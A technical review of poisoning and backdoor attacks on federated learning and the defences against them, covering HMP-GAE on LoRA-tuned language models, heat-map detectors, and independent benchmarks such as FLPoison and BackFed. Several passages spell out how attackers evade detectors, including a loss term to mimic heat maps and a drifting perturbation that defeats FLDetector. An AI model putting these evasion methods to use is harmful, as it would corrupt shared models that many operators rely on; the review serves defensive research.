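The HMP-GAE defence uses a graph autoencoder on the server to find malicious clients. It combines a summary of each client's update with what it stored about that client in earlier rounds. To compute the summary, the server multiplies the client's two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and subtracts the current shared correction. Comparing the matrices directly could mislead, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes both but leaves their product the same.

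The server next links each client with its nearest neighbours. Each client and its neighbours form one hyperedge of a hypergraph. A hyperedge can join several points at once, whereas an edge in an ordinary graph joins only two. In a step called message passing, the server computes a summary of each hyperedge from its members, then updates each member with the summaries of the hyperedges it belongs to. The autoencoder tries to rebuild the links and hyperedges from the result.

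A client gets a high suspicion score $\zeta_k$ if the autoencoder rebuilds its links or hyperedges badly, or if its position has changed a lot since the previous round. The server divides each of these three errors by the median over all clients and adds them up with preset weights. The client's share of the average is then

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{-\zeta_k/\tau}}{\sum_i p_i\, e^{-\zeta_i/\tau}}$$

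where $p_k$ is its usual share, based on how much data it holds, and $\tau$ sets how harshly the server punishes suspicion. If all three preset weights and $\tau$ are 1, a typical client scores about 3. A client with errors three times the median scores 9, so its share falls to about 0.25% of a typical client's.

Li and colleagues tested HMP-GAE with two language models, Qwen-2.5 with about 0.5 billion weights and Llama-3.2 with about 1.2 billion. The models sorted AG News articles into four topics and Yahoo! Answers questions into ten. The next table gives accuracy under attack as a percentage, averaged over 50 rounds.

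| Defence | AG News, Qwen | AG News, Llama | Yahoo, Qwen | Yahoo, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FoolsGold | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| FLTrust | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
| Graph autoencoder without hypergraph message passing | 88.58 | 91.15 | 59.73 | 66.28 |
| HMP-GAE | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

HMP-GAE ranked first every time, but it beat the best of the three older defences by only 0.7 to 1.2 points. Message passing added 0.3 to 1.4 points to the simpler graph autoencoder. The table omits the variation between runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. It also has no row for plain averaging under attack, so readers cannot tell how much damage the attack would have done without a defence.

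The clients' weights are more persuasive evidence. On AG News, with five honest and two malicious clients, HMP-GAE reduced the malicious clients' weights to almost zero and kept them there, while all five honest clients kept stable weights. Multi-Krum gave malicious clients a weight of about 0.2 in some rounds. FoolsGold suppressed both attackers but also excluded one honest client for most of training.

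The paper also reports that HMP-GAE lowers "semantic entropy", which here measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible topics. A low value means that the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. The defence uses only changes in weights and never examines text, so its ability to detect false statements, as opposed to unusual updates, remains untested.

### Probe data, individual models and computing cost

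Most of these defences need inputs to test the clients' models on. In the heat-map experiments, the server had a labelled test set that covered every class. An operator may have no such data, which is also a problem for FLTrust.

DeepSight avoids the problem by using random inputs. So does *FedNIA* (2025), which feeds noise to each client's model and uses an autoencoder to look for abnormal activations layer by layer. Noise is easy to generate and reveals nothing about anyone's data. But a backdoor that responds only to a particular trigger may leave a model's response to noise almost unchanged. *CrowdGuard* (2022) instead has each client test other clients' models on its own data. This gives the server a wide range of realistic tests, but it exposes each client's model to other clients unless they run the tests in protected hardware.

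All of these defences also require the server to see each client's model separately, so they cannot run under ordinary secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Noise that clients add for privacy is another obstacle because it alters the gradients Grad-CAM uses to compute its maps. *Balancing Privacy Protection and Interpretability in Federated Learning* (2023) treats privacy and interpretability as a trade-off.

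Computing time varies a good deal between defences. GradCAM-AE took 35.7 seconds on average in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, compared with 29.7 for Multi-Krum and 40.5 for FAA-DL. The 20% increase over Multi-Krum is modest for 20 clients on a workstation. The server runs each client's model only once, on one image, and then trains a small autoencoder. With 1,000 clients, it would have to load and run 1,000 models in every round, which may be too much for a roadside unit. Simpler statistical fingerprints suit small devices better.

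The language-model defence is more demanding. In its formulas, the summary of an update has one entry for every weight in the adapted matrices, which could mean about 350 million entries for the smaller Qwen model. A first layer that reduced them to 64 numbers would have 22 billion weights, about 45 times as many as the language model. The description of the experiments suggests that Li and colleagues used the much smaller thin matrices as input instead. They ran the experiments on a graphics card with 96 GB of memory, far more than most edge servers have.

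### Honest clients with rare data

Like distance-based rules, feature-level defences can mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. For instance, a model trained only on a camera's night-time traffic images may produce a strange heat map for a daytime photograph.

Li and colleagues saw signs of this with language models. HMP-GAE had the lowest average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but other defences did better on a few Yahoo topics, including sports and politics. The researchers suggest that lowering a client's weight can also remove useful knowledge about a topic, and that relationships shared by many clients may represent rare topics poorly.

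*Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, examines whether averaging models from clients with dissimilar data distorts Grad-CAM heat maps so that they no longer reflect how the model makes its decisions. Detection can work without accurate explanations, as long as honest clients' maps resemble one another and malicious clients' maps don't resemble them. But an operator who uses a heat map to understand why the server rejected a hospital would need the explanation to be accurate.

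### Attackers who know the defence

The experiments with heat maps and graph autoencoders mainly show that these defences catch attacks designed to evade other checks. The 2024 graph autoencoder attack keeps a malicious model close to the others in distance and correlation, but does not try to keep its heat map normal. The Fang attack and MPAF predate the heat-map defences. Li and colleagues' attackers limit how far their LoRA corrections stray from the shared ones, but do not try to keep HMP-GAE's reconstruction errors low.

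An attacker who knew about the heat maps could aim at them directly. Every client receives the shared model, so it can compute that model's heat map $M_t(x)$ for any image $x$ it holds. It could then train its malicious model to minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda \sum_x \|M_{\text{mal}}(x) - M_t(x)\|^2$$

The first term rewards harm, and the second keeps the malicious heat maps close to those of the shared model. This resembles how model replacement hides a backdoor, and it requires no eavesdropping. The server picks its test image at random, so the attacker can't prepare for a specific image but can train on many similar ones.

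A heat map's small size makes it easy to analyse, but would also help such an attacker. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 128-by-128-pixel image of a traffic sign to four-by-four grids. The server's autoencoder would then assess a model of about 11 million weights using 16 numbers per image. Many harmful models could produce the same 16 numbers as an honest participant's model.

An untargeted attacker would still find this difficult, because a model that classifies images badly is likely to rely on the wrong parts of them. But a backdoored model can process the server's test image normally and produce a normal heat map, because the image contains no trigger. Zheng and colleagues expect backdoored models to have distinctive heat maps, but they left testing this to future work.

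There is some evidence that attackers can manipulate features. *Venomancer* reports that its backdoor, whose triggers people can hardly see, withstood DeepSight. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) describes an attack on a federated model's explanations, in which malicious clients skew the colours of their images. That attack aims to distort heat maps, while an attacker trying to evade detection would want to keep them unchanged, but both depend on a client controlling the model from which the server draws its map.

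## Independent tests of published attacks and defences

In nearly all the simulations described so far, the people who designed the attack or defence also tested it, and they chose the dataset, the number of malicious clients and the rival methods. Other studies have since re-run published methods under common conditions, or under conditions closer to a commercial product's. The four studies below aren't fully independent, since Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr, who designed the Min-Max attack, co-wrote two of them.

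### Attackers at the scale of a real product

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that in a system with thousands to billions of phones, an attacker could plausibly control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into devices. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among specialists. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had mostly assumed 20% to 50%.

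They justify such small shares on economic grounds. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large undetected botnet, or take over a popular app. The attacker would also need engineers to update its code as the app's training task changed, which happens often. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company might reach a tenth of the clients, but would probably also control the server, and an aggregation rule cannot protect against a malicious server.

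They then simulated both kinds of attacker on three datasets: CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer) and Purchase (shopping records). The data poisoners trained on large numbers of mislabelled examples, because more examples produce a larger update. The model poisoners trained the model to make more errors, then enlarged the update as far as the aggregation rule allowed. Plain averaging does not limit the size of updates, so against it they could multiply the update by as much as $10^{20}$. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

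| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning. The 0.01% figure for CIFAR-10 can't describe a fixed group of attackers, because that share of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

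Plain averaging did well mainly because the server rarely picked a malicious client. With 50 FEMNIST clients per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, the server picks a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. The model is then ruined, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that it learns nothing further. But they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so the table can show its accuracy before the attack. That measure is fair only if the operator notices the collapse and restores an earlier model.

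The result also depends on having few clients per round. Production systems may use up to 5,000, according to the paper. If 0.01% of clients were still malicious, about 40% of rounds that size would include an attacker, and plain averaging would probably fail within the first few rounds.

### A cap on the length of updates

The evidence for norm bounding, the paper's name for norm clipping, is stronger. It was tested against attackers who knew the cap on update norms. With up to 1% of clients malicious, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, whether the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. When 10% of FEMNIST clients were malicious, accuracy fell more with the trimmed mean than with norm bounding, although only the trimmed mean is supported by a proof.

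Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean withstood long attacks better than norm bounding. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, to see whether the damage would build up over time. The first two defences lost no accuracy, while norm bounding, which never removes a malicious update, lost just under five points.

Norm bounding also sacrifices little accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, it reached 86.6%, the same as plain averaging and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1%, Cao, Jia and Gong's certified ensemble 74.2%, CRFL 64.1% and Krum 46.9%. If attacks are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues believe, an operator using one of the less accurate defences would lose accuracy every day for protection it seldom needs.

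They recommend an even simpler defence against data poisoning, which is to cap the number of examples each client trains on. An honest client held about 20 FEMNIST images on average, whereas each data poisoner in the main experiments used 20,000. The app could enforce the cap on the phone, because an attacker who only corrupts data can't change the app.

### Three objections to the production figures

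The study covers only untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that plain averaging or norm bounding can stop a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in systems with advanced defences, even though label flipping by a few clients hardly affects overall accuracy.

Their limits on the attacker's share also assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. That is reasonable for a company that controls its app and can verify phones, but an open network of sensors may have no such checks. Attacks such as MPAF and PoisonedFL need only enrolled accounts, so the attacker does not have to buy phones.

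Even with real devices, cost limits the number of malicious clients rather than their share. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The same share is 100 phones out of a million, or $2,500, and three or four phones out of the 34,000 clients in the FEMNIST simulation. A limit on the malicious share that is realistic for a keyboard app with a billion users may therefore be far too low for a city's traffic sensors.

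One bad device in a federation of twenty is 5% of the clients, 500 times the limit for model poisoning. It also takes part in every round, so the server can't rely on rarely picking it. The only small federations Shejwalkar and colleagues consider are made up of organisations such as banks and hospitals. In their simulations, users who gave these organisations poisoned data had no effect, even under plain averaging. They didn't simulate model poisoning. They consider it impractical because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but a camera on a lamp post has neither protection.

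### Six faults in defence experiments

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers from leading venues for weaknesses in how researchers test defences and described six pitfalls.

| Fault | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| A dataset on which attacks do little damage | about 30% used only MNIST |
| Similar data on every client | about 50% |
| A training algorithm that learns slowly (FedSGD) | about 40% |
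| No test at cross-device scale | 76% |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% |

Most of these faults make a defence look better than it is. Slow training gives the attacker more rounds to do harm, so it can instead make a defence look worse than it is, or make one look necessary when faster training would have been enough.

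Khan and colleagues showed the effect of these choices by re-testing the trimmed mean, usually with 20% of clients malicious. Under the Fang attack with FedAvg, accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST but by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10, with the same rule and the same share of attackers. Testing only on MNIST would have suggested that the trimmed mean solves the problem.

The way researchers divide a dataset matters nearly as much. One common method, from Fang and colleagues' 2019 paper, sorts clients into groups, one per class, and gives everyone in a group much the same mix of data, so an honest client always has others like it. With Fashion-MNIST divided very unevenly by this method, the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 84% to 75%. With an uneven Dirichlet division ($\alpha = 0.1$), the same attack lowered it from 86% to 59%, and a stronger attack by Shejwalkar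 and Houmansadr lowered it to 51%. Both divisions count as "non-IID" in a paper's summary, despite the difference in losses.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one and repeated the attack. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, compared with 43% on the full, balanced dataset, so the unbalanced system looked more robust. But its average accuracy per class was only 27%. Under attack, the system still classified the common class, which made up about half of the data, fairly well, but not the rare classes. In an edge network, a rare class might be the one that matters, such as pedestrians on a motorway.

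### FLDetector and FedRecover tested again

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its last one and flags clients whose updates deviate from the prediction. In tests by Khan and colleagues, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest ones, but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this failure to FEMNIST's natural division by writer, which makes honest updates differ more from each other and malicious ones harder to distinguish.

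They also designed an adaptive attack. A malicious client computes the update that the server expects from it and adds a small perturbation $P$:

$$V_t = V_{t-1} + \hat{\mathcal H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) + P$$

The length of $P$ is the average gap between predicted and actual updates, so the malicious client's update differs from its prediction by no more than a typical client's does. Each prediction starts from the client's own previous update, which already contains the earlier perturbations, so small shifts in one direction add up. If the typical gap is 0.05, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can shift its update by 0.5 over ten rounds without exceeding that gap in any round.

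When 20% of clients were malicious and training used FedAvg, FLDetector missed all the attackers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, and two-thirds of them on CIFAR-10. With FedSGD on MNIST, it missed all the attackers and removed 45% of the honest clients. The attack failed outright only on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, when 5% or 10% of clients were malicious. These detection rates don't show how much such a careful attacker could reduce accuracy.

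FedRecover repairs a model after an attack by estimating what honest clients would have sent. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% before the attack. It fell short of the pre-attack accuracy by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 points on CIFAR-10.

Retraining from scratch was a strong alternative to FedRecover. In one comparison, FedRecover asked clients for exact updates in 40 of 200 rounds and reached about 76% accuracy. Retraining with only the honest clients for 40 rounds reached about 80%. It also required no stored updates, whereas FedRecover's records for one MNIST run took up about 200 GB. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both methods recovered fully when the clients trained with FedAvg.

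The original FedRecover experiments used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and an attack cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81%. With well-tuned FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%. Using FedAvg therefore prevented most of the damage that FedRecover was meant to repair.

FedRecover had little effect when the detector made many errors. When the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of honest ones, recovery raised the attacked model's accuracy on FEMNIST only from 66% to 67%.

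### Why history fails when clients seldom return

Khan and colleagues didn't test FLDetector or FedRecover in cross-device training. They consider both incompatible with it because a typical client takes part too rarely to leave a usable record.

In their own large experiment, they trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, treating each of 342,477 users as a client. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, filling 75,000 places in all. If it picked them at random, about 80% of users never took part, and only about one in ten of the rest took part more than once. FLDetector would therefore have had no earlier update to predict from for nearly all users.

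The same problem affects reputation scores, FoolsGold's summed updates and client momentum. It could also arise at the network edge, for instance in a fleet of cars that join training only while parked and charging.

The Stack Overflow experiment also tested plain averaging. The Fang attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious, which would require controlling more than 68,000 accounts. It did no damage when few users were malicious, though the paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. Khan and colleagues contrast this result with the production study, where attacks had some effect even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious. They urge researchers to test on datasets made for federated learning.

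The dataset probably doesn't fully explain the result. With 2% of users malicious and 50 users in each round, almost two-thirds of rounds include at least one attacker. A single attacker can push a plain average arbitrarily far, so an attack that has no effect at this rate must be limiting the size of its updates. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that limits the length of each step, which could change the effect of a very large update. The experiment shows that one well-known attack fails against plain averaging at this scale, but a cruder attack might succeed.

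### Seventeen defences under one set-up

Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison, an open-source benchmark, to compare methods that earlier papers had tested separately. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two degrees of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round, so the results apply to small federations and not to federations of phones.

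The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the model poisoning attacks. "Local steps" means that clients take several training steps between uploads, as in FedAvg. DnC (divide-and-conquer), which comes from the paper that introduced Min-Max, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates furthest along it.

| Defence | FedSGD, similar data | FedSGD, differing data | Local steps, similar data | Local steps, differing data |
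|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57.4 | 51.1 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Norm clipping | 65.8 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| Geometric median | 66.7 | 63.4 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Median | 71.4 | 61.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1 | 46.0 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 41.1 | 24.2 | 54.3 | 44.7 |
| FLAME | 74.6 | 51.7 | 75.3 | 68.0 |
| DnC | 75.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| FLTrust | 75.4 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 |

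With FedSGD and similar data across clients, FLTrust, DnC and FLAME had almost the same accuracy. When clients' data differed, DnC and FLAME each lost about 23 percentage points and finished barely above plain averaging, while Multi-Krum finished below it. Norm clipping and the geometric median, which had been mediocre, rose to second and third place. The attacks caused only part of the drop, since the defences' average accuracy without an attack also fell, from 74.7% to 63.0%.

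The ranking of the defences also changed with the training algorithm. With several local steps, DnC was best even when participants' data differed, at 75.4%, and Multi-Krum rose from 46.0% to 71.5%. A researcher who tested DnC only with FedSGD on differing data would reject it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several local steps average out small deviations and make large ones easier to spot.

FLTrust was the most consistent defence. It kept at least 88% accuracy on MNIST in all four settings, compared with 47% to 75% for plain averaging. The server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the best case for FLTrust. Even so, these results add to the doubts about GradCAM-AE's large lead over FLTrust.

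FLPoison pairs bucketing with Krum, and this combination did worse than plain averaging throughout. Bucketing had helped the median considerably in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments, but Krum tolerates fewer buckets contaminated by malicious updates than the median does. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this combination than against bucketing in general.

### Which attacks look strong

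In FLPoison, crude attacks did the most damage on CIFAR-10 when results were averaged over all the defences. Random noise lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, and reversing the sign of updates lowered it to 54.2%. The Fang attack was the only sophisticated one to do similar damage, lowering accuracy to 50.5%. Accuracy was 65.7% under Min-Max and 70.1% under ALIE, which shifts each weight by a small amount.

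This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who count the use of simple attacks as a fault because good defences stop them easily. Both findings can be true, because random noise wrecks unprotected averaging and several weak defences but does little to a strong one. Its average score therefore depends on how many weak defences a benchmark includes. An attack's average over 17 defences is a poor guide to how well it works against the one defence an operator runs.

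The ranking of attacks by damage also changed with the dataset. ALIE was among the most damaging on MNIST, where it lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula that sets the size of the shift, which gave values too small for CIFAR-10. *A Little Is Enough* had reported much more damage on CIFAR-10 with a larger shift, so a defence tested only at the formula's value could wrongly appear safe.

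Heterogeneity had an even larger effect on the Min-Max attack. With FedSGD on MNIST, average accuracy under Min-Max was 87.2% when clients' data were similar and 27.6% when the data differed. More varied data increase the distance that Min-Max permits between malicious and benign updates.

### Backdoors in the common benchmarks

FLPoison also tested attacks that plant backdoors or mislabel data. On MNIST, their average success rate was 77% under plain averaging and 76% under norm clipping, although norm clipping was sufficient against untargeted attacks in the production study. FLTrust lowered the success rate to 19%, FLAME to 22%, Bulyan to 28% and Krum to 29%. The median, one of the better defences against untargeted attacks, lowered it only to 42%.

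*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers only backdoors and selects clients at random. In the main experiments, 10% of clients were malicious and started their attack after the model had finished learning its ordinary task. In repeated attacks, malicious clients poisoned the model whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds. In a single-shot attack, they acted in only one round but greatly enlarged their updates. The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, as a percentage. The A3FL attack keeps adjusting its trigger to suit the current model.

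| Defence | Repeated, fixed trigger | Repeated, A3FL | Single shot, fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 99.4 | 23.3 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 64.5 | 0.0 |

Whether Krum or norm clipping works better depends on whether the attacker acts in a single round or over several. Clipping removes the extra length that the single-shot attack depends on, but attackers who work over several rounds keep their updates under the cap. Krum resists these attackers, but in the single-shot attack the enlarged updates were close to one another, and Krum picked one of them. Earlier work that found clipping effective against backdoors and later work that found it useless may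 therefore both be right about the attacks they tested.

The trimmed mean and the geometric median did worse than plain averaging against the repeated fixed trigger, but the backdoors also faded faster under them. After the attack stopped, the success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging and for 20 under the trimmed mean. Dao and colleagues saw the same pattern of quick success and quick forgetting when they raised the server's learning rate. They set that rate to 0.1 only for the defences that use one, so the learning rate may explain part of the difference.

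The robust learning rate defence reverses the server's step for a weight when too few clients agree on the direction. It looks best in the table, but in a test without attackers it reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging and 73.3% for norm clipping. The fixed-trigger attack also reached a 100% success rate against it at some point in the run, although the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack was low.

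No aggregation rule reliably stopped IBA, an attack that trains a small network to generate triggers. It succeeded on all CIFAR-10 test images under every rule except the robust learning rate. Some of that success did not come from poisoning, because optimised triggers fooled the clean model on up to 60% of test images before the malicious clients sent anything. IBA's 60.8% success rate under the robust learning rate could therefore mean that this rule kept the backdoor out and only an evasion attack remained.

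### Detectors that change places

BackFed also measured how well defences identify malicious updates. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, Multi-Krum found 83% of the malicious updates, and 83% of the updates it discarded were malicious. The server supplied Multi-Krum with the expected number of malicious updates in each round, which helped it. DeepSight found 10% of the malicious updates, and only 7% of those it discarded were malicious. If updates had been discarded at random, about 15% of them would have been malicious, so DeepSight discarded honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones.

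On FEMNIST, the order reversed. DeepSight found 94% of the malicious updates, and 58% of the updates it discarded were malicious. For Multi-Krum, both figures were 26%. Compared with the CIFAR-10 experiments, those on FEMNIST used 62 classes instead of 10, data divided naturally by writer, a smaller network, and 30 clients per round instead of 10. Because these all changed together, the experiments can't show which of them caused the reversal.

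On FEMNIST, FLDetector detected malicious updates about as well as random guessing would. About 10.6% of the updates it discarded were malicious, close to the 10% of clients that were malicious. The test ran for 100 rounds with 3,550 clients, so a typical client took part once or not at all, and FLDetector had almost no history of each client's updates to use.

Defences can also discard updates from honest clients. In rounds without any malicious client, FLAME discarded 39% of updates and DeepSight 26%. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the model and checks how each client's training affects that task, discarded 99%.

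### Participation, shared data and software errors

Some reversals come from details that papers seldom discuss. The distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client plants one piece of a trigger, was among the strongest data-based attacks in FLPoison. In BackFed, it did worse than an ordinary fixed trigger of the same size. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging was 38%, compared with 58% for the fixed trigger. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65%. The attack works best when all the malicious clients train in the same round. That always happens in FLPoison, where every client takes part in each round, but seldom happens when the server picks clients at random. The attack is therefore a greater danger to a group of fixed cameras that all train together than to a phone app that samples its users.

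Neurotoxin, which hides backdoors in weights that honest clients barely change, works better when the malicious clients share one dataset, because they then choose similar weights. When their data differs, they choose different weights, and their combined choices include more of those that honest training soon overwrites.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. A3FL's official code allowed triggers with pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Another attack's code contained a faulty copy of DeepSight that detected far less than the real one, so the attack looked better at evading DeepSight than it was. Readers could not have discovered either error from the numbers reported in the original papers.

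The benchmarks leave out much of the recent work. Neither FLPoison's 17 defences nor BackFed's published results include FoundationFL or any defence that uses heat maps or graph autoencoders. FLPoison also omits nearest-neighbour mixing, but the ByzFL library includes it, so other researchers can use that code to check whether the method does better than bucketing.

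## Experiments with edge servers, peer-to-peer links and small devices

In most of the tests so far, every client reports directly to one server and every update arrives on time. In many edge networks, however, edge servers may combine updates before they reach the central server, devices may exchange models without any server, and slow devices may report late or not at all. Each of these differences affects how many attackers a defence can withstand.

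### Two medians instead of one

Suppose 100 clients report to ten edge servers, with ten clients each. Each edge server sends the central server the median of its clients' updates, and the central server takes the median of the ten results. An attacker who controls six clients in a group can set that group's median, and an attacker who sets six group medians can set the final result. The attacker therefore needs only 36 clients, compared with 51 if the central server took a single median over all 100.

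An attacker who only wants to do damage needs even fewer clients. The median of an even number of values is usually the average of the middle two, so five malicious clients in a group of ten can control one of those two values and move the average as far as they like. Five such groups out of ten can do the same at the central server, so 25 of the 100 clients are enough, compared with 50 for a single median. Each extra layer of medians roughly halves the share of clients that an attacker needs.

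These figures assume that the attacker can choose which clients to take over. If it infected 36 clients at random, only about one group in ten would contain six or more of them. Two layers can withstand more malicious clients than one layer if those clients are badly placed for the attack. If 40 malicious clients filled four groups and each of the other six groups contained four more, the final result would still lie within the range of honest values, even though 64 of the 100 clients were malicious. But edge servers often group devices by location, which helps an attacker who can reach all the devices in a few districts.

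An attacker who takes over an edge server doesn't need to control any of its clients, because the server can ignore their updates and send any result. *TIERSECAGG* (2026), a paper on hierarchical training in which clients vote on whether each weight should rise or fall, lists such fabricated results as a threat. If the centre takes a median, one compromised edge server among ten has the same influence as six malicious clients in one group. If the centre takes a plain average, that one server can set the result to any value. A robust rule at the edge doesn't help, because the compromised server runs it.

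A robust rule at the centre alone can also miss attackers, because averaging at the edge hides them. Suppose honest updates to one weight have a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client's update is 5 away from their mean. The edge server could easily spot it. But if the edge server averages it with nine honest updates, the average shifts by only about 0.5, while averages of ten honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.32. The average that reaches the centre is then about 1.6 standard deviations off, which is not unusual. *SHFL* (2024) therefore seems right to place defences at both levels. It described the effect of poisoning on two-level aggregation as an open research problem.

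### Hierarchical training under attack

In *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems*, Alqattan (2025) simulated 100 clients training image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the flat system, all clients reported to a cloud server. The three-level system added 20 edge servers with five clients each, and the four-level system added four more servers between the edge servers and the cloud. Every server took a plain average. An earlier conference paper on the same experiments, *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024), called such assessments relatively scarce.

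Untargeted data poisoning did little harm. When ten clients trained on randomly mislabelled MNIST digits, the error rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Ten clients that reversed the signs of their models' weights did considerable harm to the flat system but not to the hierarchical systems.

Alqattan attributes the difference to the extra layers of averaging, but plain averaging in layers gives the same result as a single average, so the hierarchy alone can't explain it. The hierarchical systems also trained for longer. Over 20 rounds at the cloud, clients took part in 20 rounds in the flat system, 40 in the three-level system and 120 in the four-level system. This extra training may have repaired some of the damage, and may also explain why the hierarchical systems were more accurate without an attack.

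Alqattan's results are weak evidence that hierarchical training can survive many compromised edge servers. The paper reports that when ten of the 20 edge servers reversed the signs of their models, the error rate rose by at most 0.4 points on the two simpler datasets and by three to four points on CIFAR-10. But ten reversed models would have nearly cancelled the ten honest ones, making the average useless. The graph of these results gives the malicious share in per cent, so "ten" probably means 10%, or two servers. Reversing two models would shrink the average model's weights by about a fifth, which would change few of its predictions.

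The backdoor attack success rate was highest in the four-level system, followed by the three-level and the flat system, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The extra rounds may again be responsible, because they gave malicious clients more opportunities to train the backdoor. The success rate rose further when all the malicious clients were in an area covered by two edge servers, where a client can connect to both and so may count twice.

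Neural Cleanse, a defence that removes neurons a backdoor appears to use, greatly reduced the attack's success rate. The cloud server runs it on the shared model, so the server does not need to see any client's update.

In another set of simulations, Alqattan made half of the clients or edge servers malicious and tried to tell malicious edge servers from honest ones by how much their models differed. This was harder in the four-level system when the attackers were spread across the network, perhaps because each layer of averaging hides part of the difference.

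### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, also called decentralised federated learning, each device trains its own copy of the model, exchanges it with its neighbours and combines what it receives with its own. The neighbours might be cars or drones within radio range. Because a device receives only its neighbours' models, its safety depends on how many of those neighbours are malicious. Even if only five of 50 devices (10%) are malicious, two of a device's three neighbours could be attackers. A device's one advantage over a server is that it has one trusted model, its own.

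Malicious changes also travel. An honest device that averages in a harmful model passes part of the harm on to its own neighbours in the next round. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied which devices an attacker should take over to make the most of this. They describe the network by a matrix $W$, in which $W_{ik}$ is the weight that device $i$ gives to device $k$'s model. The entries of $W^t$ then show how much of device $k$'s model reaches device $i$ after $t$ exchanges. For a set $M$ of malicious devices, a set $H$ of honest ones and $T$ rounds, the attacker's influence is

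$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in M} (W^t)_{ik}$$

In a network of four devices, one is at the centre and linked to the other three. Under the weights that Gabrielli and Tolomei use, each outer device gives the centre's model a weight of ¼ and its own ¾, and the centre gives each of the four models ¼. An attacker at the centre has an influence of 0.25 after one round and 0.5 after two. An attacker at an outer device has an influence of only 0.08 after one round and 0.21 after two, because its changes must pass through the centre to reach the other outer devices.

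Under plain averaging, an attacker's position matters less as training continues, because every device's model eventually spreads evenly through a connected network. Position matters more for backdoors, which may fade after a few links.

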